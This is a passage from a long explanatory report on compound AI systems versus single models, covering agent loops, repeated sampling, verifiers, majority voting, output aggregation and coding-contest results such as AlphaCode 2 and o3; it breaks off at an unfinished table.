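# Compound AI systems compared with single models: how much they gain, why, and whether it lasts

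## What is a compound AI system?

A compound AI system handles a task with several interacting components, at least one of which is an AI model. The other components may be further calls to the same model, a search engine, a program that runs code, or a checker that accepts or rejects answers. This definition follows *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, February 2024), a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory.

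A large language model is a statistical program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes a reply by making that prediction repeatedly. On its own it has no memory between calls and no loop. It "answers one prompt and stops", as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) puts it. It can write a request to run a program, but other software has to run the program. A bare model call is a single call to the model with no tools, retrieved documents or outside checking.

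Since 2023, compound systems have often had the best results in coding, mathematics and question answering. People disagree about how much of that lead comes from the added components and whether those components still help once a better model is available.

### One bug, two ways of fixing it

Anthropic's guide to testing AI systems, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes the example of a login page with a bug that lets people in when the password field is empty.

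Suppose a programmer takes this bug to a bare model. She pastes in a description of the problem and the function she suspects, and the model returns a corrected function. The model has only the pasted text, so if the fault is in another file, its fix relies on a guess about that file. The model also hasn't run the new code, so the programmer has to copy it into the project and run the tests herself.

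Now suppose she gives the same description to a compound system with access to the project. The software around the model adds a list of permitted operations to the prompt: read a file, edit a file, run the tests. The model first asks to read the files in the login folder, and the software puts their contents into the next prompt. The model replies with an edit, the software applies it, and the model requests a test run. A test that submits an empty password passes, but another that submits no password value fails. The software adds the error message to the next prompt, the model writes a second edit, and both tests pass before the programmer receives the change.

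In this report, "scaffold" and "harness" both mean the software around the model, which supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Hugging Face distinguishes the two, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs and stops the loop, but also notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model.

A tool is any outside function that the model can request, such as a file editor, a database or a web search. Code execution is a tool that runs a program and returns its output. A retriever fetches documents relevant to the task and adds them to the input before the model answers. In the login example, it might pick out the dozen files that deal with passwords from thousands. Retrieval was already common in business by early 2024. Zaharia and colleagues report that the software company Databricks found that 60% of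 applications built on language models used retrieval and 30% chained several steps together.

The tests in the example act as a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this, and where no mechanical check exists, a second model can grade the answer. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, as Anthropic notes, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Model graders handle open-ended answers better, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human judgement.

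Repeated sampling takes advantage of the variation in a model's replies. The scaffold can request twenty separate fixes for the login bug, run the tests on each and return one that passes. Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Selection is choosing which answer to return. A system with high coverage but no good verifier may produce the right fix and return the wrong one.

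Finally, a router sends each request to one of several models, such as a cheap model for easy questions and an expensive one for hard questions. Zaharia and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, a router that learns from a small set of examples and could match the best single service at up to 90% lower cost.

### The act-and-observe loop

The login-fixing system is an agent because its model works in a loop, where it acts, receives the result and acts again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting", described an early form of this loop for language models.

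At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). An ordinary agent chooses from a fixed set of actions A, such as the operations a website allows. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context so that later steps can build on it. A thought might split a question into parts, record what a search found, or propose another search.

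For factual questions, the researchers gave the model three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if no such page existed. "Lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer. For the main experiments, they did no further training and instead prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, with a few worked examples of the thought-action-observation pattern, six for one set of questions and three for another.

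The loop changed the kinds of mistakes the model made more than it reduced their number. Yao and colleagues read samples of right and wrong answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require at least two Wikipedia passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools, and for none with ReAct. But faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the agent got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and useless search results caused another 23%.

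The reason the loop helped, where it did, is disputed. ReAct beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance in this game to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions. It also finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. This is a serious objection to the original prompting method, but not to the basic loop of action and observation, which Hugging Face still puts at the core of language-model agents in 2026.

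### The Berkeley post

Zaharia and colleagues claimed that the best AI results were increasingly coming from compound systems. Their examples included AlphaCode 2, which generates and filters programs for coding contests, AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a symbolic geometry engine, and Medprompt, which uses GPT-4 to answer medical exam questions.

1. **Returns on effort.** Some tasks are easier to improve by designing a system than by training a larger model. Suppose, they wrote, that the best model solves 30% of coding contest problems and that tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that samples many programs and tests each one might reach 80%. These three figures are an illustration and not a measurement, though the post points to AlphaCode as work of this kind. A team can also revise a system much faster than it can wait for a training run.
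2. **Changing information.** A model's knowledge stops at its training data, so fresh facts have to come from search or retrieval. Permissions raise a similar problem. If an assistant may use only the files that a particular employee has the right to open, something outside the model has to enforce the rule.
3. **Control and trust.** Training influences a model's behaviour but can hardly guarantee that it will never do a given thing. A system can filter outputs, attach citations and check facts.
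4. **Cost.** One model comes with one level of quality and one price. Code completion in an editor calls for something cheaper than the best model, while a person might gladly pay several dollars for a correct legal opinion, and a developer needs a system to put the larger budget to use.

The second and third of these reasons depend least on how good models are, because even a far better model would still lack this morning's prices or an employer's access rules. The first reason depends on relative returns, which a large jump in model ability could change. The fourth has weakened since 2024, because a reasoning model (a model trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering) can vary how much computation it uses on a question without external components.

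The post also predicts that compound systems "will remain a leading paradigm even as models improve" and will probably be the best way to get the most out of AI. The writers had some stake in this, since they present their own research on tools for building such systems and recommend products from Databricks, where they had colleagues. But they also acknowledge drawbacks. A model is differentiable, meaning that a training program can calculate how a small change to each of its internal numbers would affect the error, and adjust all of them together. A search engine or a code interpreter doesn't allow this calculation, so a whole system is harder to tune than a single model. This difference gives some support to the view that better models will make most of the surrounding components unnecessary.

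### Better than what?

Whether a system beats a model depends on what the model was allowed to do. The Berkeley post gives an example from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Google announced a score of 90.04% for its Gemini model, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini's score came from a procedure that sampled 32 reasoned answers to each question and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. GPT-4 had answered from a simple prompt with five examples. With that same prompt, Gemini scored 83.7%, so the procedure added about six points and put Gemini ahead of GPT-4.

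Three opponents are worth keeping apart:

- **A bare model call.** A win here shows that the whole package is useful. The reason could be better information, better tools, or simply more computation.
- **One agent with the same tools.** This is the natural opponent for a multi-agent system, in which several model instances divide a task and pass messages to each other. Both sides can search and run code, so tool access no longer explains a win. The larger team may still have spent more.
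- **One model with equal computation.** Here both sides have the same test-time computation, the computation that goes into answering as opposed to training. The single model may spend its share on a longer chain of reasoning, or on many answers and a vote. A win in such a matched-computation comparison is evidence for the arrangement of the parts, provided that both sides also had the same information.

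A vote over many answers is strictly a compound system under the Berkeley definition, because it takes several model calls. It still belongs with the third baseline, because it is the simplest way to spend more on one model.

Yao and colleagues' results for PaLM-540B show how much the choice matters. The second column of scores is for Fever, which tests whether a model can judge if Wikipedia supports a claim.

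| Method | HotpotQA (% exact match) | Fever (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model call | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Bare call with written-out reasoning | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Wikipedia actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote over 21 reasoned answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, with the vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct beat an agent that could take the same Wikipedia actions but wrote no thoughts. It lost narrowly to a single direct call to the model, and by six points to a vote over 21 sampled answers produced without Wikipedia. Whether ReAct looks like a success therefore depends on the baseline. Methods that combined ReAct with voting did best on both tests, and they needed only three to five sampled answers to match the 21-answer vote. That comparison is still uneven, because the combined methods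 also used computation for searching and could read pages that the voting model never saw.

### Where the model ends

In 2022 it was easy to separate the model from the rest of the system. The model predicted text, and the prompt and scaffold turned it into an agent. The *ReAct* experiments suggested that this would change. When smaller versions of PaLM were only prompted, ReAct gave the worst results of four methods. Yao and colleagues then trained those models on 3,000 successful runs, and ReAct became the best of the four. After this training, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher with ReAct than a model almost eight times its size did with any of the prompting methods.

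This kind of training has since become routine. Hugging Face describes a process in which a harness runs many agent loops in parallel, each run receives a score, and a training program uses the scores to update the model. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 model that the company promotes for browsing, computer use and software engineering. OpenAI lists web search, a code interpreter and a command shell among the tools the model supports.

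The word "call" has also become ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) introduced a service that runs a complete harness, including tools and subordinate agents, in response to a single request from the customer's program. Some products sold under one model's name also make several calls internally. A "single model" in a product comparison may therefore be a compound system by any reasonable definition. Anthropic similarly notes that a test of an agent measures the model and its harness together. To measure the effect of either one, an experimenter has to hold the other fixed.

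### The interest for AI safety

Nobody can yet read a large model's internal numbers well enough to say in general why it gave an answer. In a compound system, a person can at least read the messages that pass between the parts, add a check between them, or replace one part without changing the rest. If compound systems also perform best, developers can build systems that people can inspect without giving up performance, but if one model trained as a whole performs better, competition pushes developers toward that harder-to-inspect design.

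*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made an early case for building advanced AI from many parts. Much of the earlier writing had pictured very advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler instead proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a growing collection of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design. The collection would include the service of developing new services, and as a whole it could be as general as any single agent.

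Drexler argued by analogy with human organisations, which manage tasks beyond any one person by dividing the labour. Different specialists can learn organic chemistry and financial management in parallel because the two fields have little in common. He expected machine learning to benefit from the same separation, even if the components were opaque, since developers could still control what information and resources each one received. In his view, giving a complex task to a single black box would reproduce the division of labour inside it, where developers could not see it.

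A single large language model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, which weakens one part of Drexler's argument. He found it difficult to imagine what "single-system generalization" could even mean across the whole range of human knowledge. The case for inspectable boundaries between components doesn't require the components to be specialists, but it does require much of the work to cross those boundaries. An agent made of one large model in a simple loop leaves a readable record of its tool calls, but most of its reasoning may happen inside the model.

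## How can many calls beat one?

The simplest compound system sends the same prompt to the same model many times. It adds no tools and no new information, yet it often does better than a single call, as the 21-answer vote did in the *ReAct* experiments.

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore follow different lines of reasoning, and a model that usually gets the question wrong may sometimes get it right.

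### Coverage

Suppose that each answer to a question has probability p of being right, independently of the others. One answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, and all k answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 5%, ten samples contain a right answer 40% of the time, and 50 samples contain one 92% of the time.

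The formula applies to a single question. For a set of questions with an average p of 5%, coverage may be much lower. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a tenth of the questions and no chance of solving the rest, fifty samples give a coverage of 10%, not 92%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average p into the formula gives only an upper bound on coverage whenever difficulty varies. Under a standard statistical model of varying difficulty, they find that the share of unsolved questions shrinks in proportion to k^−α, where α is small if many questions have a p close to zero. With α = ½, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples.

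Measured coverage does rise slowly but for a very long time. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now several generations old. Their five tasks were two sets of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), formal proofs, programming contests and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. To estimate coverage at k samples, they drew a larger number N, counted the c right answers, and calculated the chance that k answers picked at random from the N would include a right one:

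pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k), averaged over problems

Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%. Some of the MATH gain may be lucky guessing, because only the final answer counted. But when the researchers read 105 solutions in which a larger model, Llama-3-8B, had reached the right answer to a GSM8K problem, over 90% were soundly reasoned. More sampling cannot raise coverage if p is zero. No Pythia model of any size solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

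### A perfect verifier

Coverage is not accuracy, because the system still has to return one answer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review, recommends measuring coverage, returned-answer accuracy and conditional selection accuracy separately. Conditional selection accuracy is how often the system returns a right answer when it has at least one, so:

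returned-answer accuracy = coverage × conditional selection accuracy

A perfect verifier makes the last term 100%, so accuracy equals coverage. Proof checkers for formal mathematics come close, as do good enough software test suites.

Many attempts by a weaker model can beat one attempt by a stronger model. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one fix passed the tests for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43%. Even five attempts with DeepSeek solved more bugs than one with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for less money. Using the same scaffold for all three models, Brown and colleagues spent $10.80 in total on five DeepSeek attempts per bug and solved 29.6%. One attempt per bug with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, and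 one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

The 56% figure may be too high, because the same tests picked the successful fix and scored it, so a wrong fix that passed them counted as a success. For 11.3% of the bugs, the tests also gave different results on different runs of the same code, although removing those bugs left the findings similar. In the contest problems, the tests could instead reject correct solutions. Of 122 problems with known Python solutions, 35 had a supposedly correct solution that failed the tests.

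### An imperfect verifier

Wrongly rejecting a good answer usually just costs more samples. Wrongly accepting a bad one is worse, because the system stops and returns it.

Let the verifier accept a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. A single sample is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system draws up to N samples and returns the first one accepted, its chance of returning a right answer is, in the notation of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026):

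S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Accuracy therefore approaches a/s as N grows but can't exceed it.

If p is again 5%, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will accept 500 right answers and 475 wrong ones from every 10,000 samples. About 51% of the accepted answers are therefore right.

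| Samples allowed | Coverage | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.9% | 31.3% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 51.0% | 48.4% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 100.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0.0% |

A verifier multiplies the odds of being right by τ/f, which is 20 in this example, so odds of 1 to 19 become 20 to 19. The same verifier would raise a model with p = 1% to 17% accuracy and one with p = 50% to 95%. A weak model therefore needs a much better verifier than a strong one does to reach the same accuracy.

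Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks that both have extended versions with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as the truth, with at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. In one typical false positive, a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

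Weaker models produced such false positives more often. For several of them, even the solutions that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, so they couldn't match GPT-4o however many times they resampled.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each right answer a value of 1, each false positive a penalty, and no answer a value of 0. When the penalty was four times the value of a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. Extra attempts did harm because easy tasks were mostly solved early, and on the hard tasks that remained, a passing answer was more likely to be a false positive. False positives rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and they couldn't explain why. They used only coding tasks with human-written tests,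 which real users often don't have.

Later work on mathematics supports this. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed the verifier, and had human experts check a sample of the passing answers. Passing answers were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated how often passing answers were wrong.

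A language model used as a verifier can have high error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. With those rates, the verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 2.5. At p = 5%, about 12% of the accepted answers would be right, and at p = 50%, about 71%.

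Checking each answer several times is a weaker remedy than it would be if the checks erred independently. With independent errors, requiring all n checks to pass would cut the false-positive rate from f to fⁿ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this calculation for a language-model verifier that it ran three times on each chain of reasoning. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated checks of one answer are not independent. A grader fooled once by a slick but faulty argument is likely to be fooled again. With a majority vote among graders, extra checks can lower the ceiling if they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

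A softer option is to use the verifier's score as a weight. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) weights each answer by P × V^α, where P is the model's own probability for the answer, V is the verifier's score, and α sets how much that score counts. A large α helps if the verifier is informative, but it also amplifies the verifier's mistakes (roughly in proportion to α while they are small), so α has to be tuned to the verifier.

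### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. It works well when right answers match and wrong ones vary. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers. On half the questions the model is right with probability 0.85, and on the other half with probability 0.4.

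| Votes | Accuracy on easy half | Accuracy on hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 51% |

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by nearly nine points on the easy half of the questions and lowers it by almost five on the hard half. Going from three votes to five slightly lowers overall accuracy, because the easy half has little left to gain while the hard half is still falling. With more votes, overall accuracy approaches 50%, the share of questions on which the model's more common answer is right.

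The example comes from *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* by Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on the Berkeley post. They also looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-3.5, using multiple-choice questions about physics, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and the truth of public claims, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On a set of 500 public claims, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. The model chose the right verdict on one claim 67% of the time, so voting over many calls reliably gave the right answer. On another claim, it chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so the wrong one reliably won the vote. The pattern remained when the model filtered out answers it judged incorrect before the vote. Chen and colleagues could predict the accuracy curve from a modest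 number of calls, which helps a developer choose how many to make.

When a problem has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Bay and Yearick show this effect in an existing set of 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, although the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Accuracy from voting had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, reached 88%.

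Brown and colleagues had found the same gap with Llama-3-8B on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers by voting, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and with a combination of the two, but the largest improvement from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The share of covered problems answered correctly therefore fell from about 49% to 42%. Right answers to the newly covered problems turned up too rarely to win a vote.

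### Voting with reasoning models

These experiments used models that wrote fairly short solutions. A reasoning model can try several approaches and check its work within one call, so it might gain less from voting. Voting is still common, and *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) notes that it can be applied to any reasoning model without further training, as long as the answers are at least partly independent.

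The benefit of voting depends on the task. *OMIBench* (2026) tested models on olympiad-level problems that each involve several images, allowing up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning per answer. Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of votes doubled, up to the maximum of 16, which may be too few to reveal a later plateau or decline.

Voting helped less on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared 1, 5, 10 and 15 votes, and for most reasoning models, more votes didn't consistently improve accuracy. False answers became less common, largely because the models declined to answer more often. This makes sense if the model doesn't know the fact, because more samples can reveal that it is unsure but can't supply the missing fact.

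The gap between coverage and selection also persists in recent work. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), 16 samples included a right answer for 68.9% of a set of hard problems, but a voting method returned one for only 38.0%. The gap grew from 22 points with 8 samples to 31 points with 16. When only one of the 16 answers was right, voting found it 5% of the time, and picking the answer with the highest score found it 15% of the time. When three or more were right, voting was better by eight points. Stronger generators, trained verifiers and mixtures of methods helped in some settings, but all stayed far below coverage.

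Even where voting helps, it may not be the best use of the computation. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models with two methods that used the same number of tokens. One method took a vote among independent answers, and the other ran fewer chains in which each attempt built on the previous one. The sequential method did better in 95.6% of the configurations across three reasoning benchmarks.

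### Combining answers into a new one

Voting and verification choose from answers the model has already produced, but a system can also combine several answers into a new one. In synthesis, a model reads the candidate answers and writes a new one. Simpler rules can also combine answers, for example by merging two lists or keeping only the items that appear in both.

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) examines when combining calls can produce an output that no single call to the same model would give. It uses a principal-agent model, a tool from economics for studying how one party steers another with imperfect rewards. The principal is the system designer, and the agents are copies of one model with different prompts.

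An output is a list of non-negative numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …), each measuring how much of some characteristic the output has, such as the share of a reading list devoted to a topic. Linear constraints on x represent the limits of the model's abilities, for example that it can't produce some desirable quality without an undesirable one. The prompt is also imprecise, so the designer can reward only broad features that mix several characteristics. Each copy of the model produces the output that maximises its reward within these constraints and a budget on the total of x. The designer can "elicit" an output if some reward and budget lead a copy to produce it.

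In the paper's small examples there are three characteristics and two features the designer can reward, F₁ = x₁ + qx₃ and F₂ = x₂ + qx₃. The number q is how strongly the third characteristic contributes to both features. Combining outputs can then help in three ways:

- **Feasibility expansion** gets around a limit on ability. Let x₃ be desirable and x₁ and x₂ be two kinds of error, with the constraint x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂, so that the model can't do the good thing without some error. With q = 2, one prompt gives (1, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1). Keeping only what they share gives (0, 0, 1), which no copy could produce.
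- **Support expansion** brings together characteristics that one prompt can't elicit together. Suppose the designer wants an even mix of x₁ and x₂, with q = 0.6 and no limits on ability. The mix (½, ½, 0) scores 0.5 on both features, but (0, 0, 1) scores 0.6 on both at the same budget, so a copy rewarded for both features will never choose the mix. Two copies, each rewarded for one feature, give (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their average is the mix.
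- **Binding-set contraction** reaches an output that the model could produce but that no reward would make it choose. Let q = 0.2 and let the constraint be x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃, with x₃ again the only thing wanted. The pure output (0, 0, 1) is allowed, but it scores just 0.2 on each feature, while (¼, ¼, ½) scores 0.35. Separate prompts give (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both of which press against the constraint (it is "binding"). Their shared part is (0, 0, 1), which doesn't.

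Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining outputs adds nothing unless at least one of these mechanisms operates. Feasibility expansion guarantees that combining helps under some imprecise prompt, but the other two mechanisms do not. For instance, combining (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1) adds the characteristic each output lacks, but whenever the designer can elicit those three outputs, a single call can also produce (1, 1, 1). The paper gives a stricter condition that holds exactly when combining helps.

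Even a model with no limits on its abilities might not make compound systems unnecessary. Keeping only what several of its outputs share would never help, but adding the outputs together still could, because the designer's prompts might remain imprecise.

In a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the gain from combining calls depended largely on that imprecision. The task was to list papers on both complexity theory and macroeconomics, but the prompts could name only the broader fields of computer science theory and economics. Merging two lists gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest list from any single permitted prompt had 74% and 0%. When the researchers let one prompt name the two specific topics, a single call gave 52% and 51% (a paper could count towards both), so in this case a better prompt made the second call unnecessary. The other two mechanisms also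 appeared in the experiments, with smaller gains, and almost all the variations with other models, including GPT-5.4, gave consistent results.

The theory covers which outputs a designer can obtain, not how often they are correct. It treats each copy as deterministic, so it doesn't cover the random variation that makes repeated sampling work. It also leaves out tools and exchanges in which one copy responds to another.

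## How much do systems add in coding?

Programming suits compound systems because a computer can run a candidate program and check its output in seconds. Much of the early evidence comes from programming contests. A contest problem describes a task, gives at least one sample input with the correct output, and limits running time and memory. Judging software then runs the contestant's program on hidden tests.

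### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the systems that the Berkeley post used as an example. The developers took Gemini Pro, a general language model, and trained several versions of it on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human-written programs. For each new problem, the system worked in four steps:

1. The models wrote up to a million C++ programs. To make the programs differ, the system varied the randomness of the sampling and the difficulty rating and topic tags in the prompt.
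2. The system ran every program on the sample test and discarded those that failed or didn't compile. About 50,000 programs remained on average, or 5%.
3. Another model wrote new test inputs. Nobody knew the correct outputs for these, but programs that gave the same outputs were probably equivalent. The system grouped them and kept the ten largest groups.
4. A second version of Gemini Pro, trained to estimate whether a program is correct, picked the best one from each group. The system submitted these ten.

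The first step raises coverage, and the other three handle selection. Clustering matters because the system gets only ten submissions, and without clustering, all ten could repeat the same mistake.

AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests on the website Codeforces, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode of 2022. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of human entrants, compared with 46% for its predecessor.

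Large-scale sampling clearly helped AlphaCode, whose solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. But AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's result with a million. Both systems sampled, filtered and clustered programs in much the same way, so most of that 10,000-fold reduction probably came from better models for writing and scoring the programs.

### o1-ioi and o3

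OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems built on reasoning models to test whether a better model could also replace the selection procedure. OpenAI made the first, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It combined a version of the o1 model that had extra training on programming with a hand-built procedure. The second system used o3, a later model trained with much more reinforcement learning, and had no procedure designed for contests.

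IOI problems have subtasks that earn partial credit. For each subtask, o1-ioi sampled 10,000 programs and grouped them by their outputs on 256 test inputs the model had written. It ranked the groups using a learned score and test results, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier years.

The researchers also simulated Codeforces contests, which give each entrant a rating.

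| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without the selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The simple filter added 285 points, more than twice the 122 points that clustering and ranking added together. Switching to o3 then added 510 points.

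At the live 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The samples therefore often included good programs that the system failed to pick.

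OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, which postdated its training data. It scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. The system drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, instead of clustering them. Within a single sample, o3 could write and run code. On some problems it wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of a faster one, a version of the testing that OpenAI had built by hand into o1-ioi.

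The researchers concluded that these learned habits had "eliminated the need" for the hand-built procedure. o3 did win gold without it, but the entry was still a system that used code execution, 1,024 samples and a selection rule. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives no olympiad score for o3 with a single sample or with the old procedure, so it's unclear how much o3 gained from sampling or could have gained from better selection.

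### Contests in 2025 and 2026

Most AI entries in coding contests have been systems, though news reports often credit the results to a single model. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's entry solved all 12, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that it used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". But GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, the experimental model chose which to submit, and both could compile and test their code. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the hardest one on the ninth submission.

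Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems and would have placed second. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work using all the agents' attempts. The contest organisers confirmed Google's solutions but didn't examine the system that produced them.

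OpenAI also entered the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan in July 2026. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that its entry solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists could solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the entry as one model, comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness that let it use more computation. Two hours into the contest, the system had failed several times on two problems, and it needed about another hour to solve one of them. Repeated attempts therefore helped on at least one problem, though probably only because the model was already close to solving it.

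None of these results separates the model's contribution from the system's. NVIDIA's researchers come closest to doing so with open models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used mass sampling, clustering and ranking to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) later measured the same model at 40.7%, or about 244 points, with one answer per problem. Gold required 438.3 points.

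Ficek and colleagues also trained two models and built a system called GenCorrect around them. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ from one another. The next round's prompt includes the scores and some of the earlier programs. Five rounds use up the official limit of 50 submissions. The table gives points out of 600 on the 2025 olympiad.

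| Stage | Smaller model (Nano) | Larger model (Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
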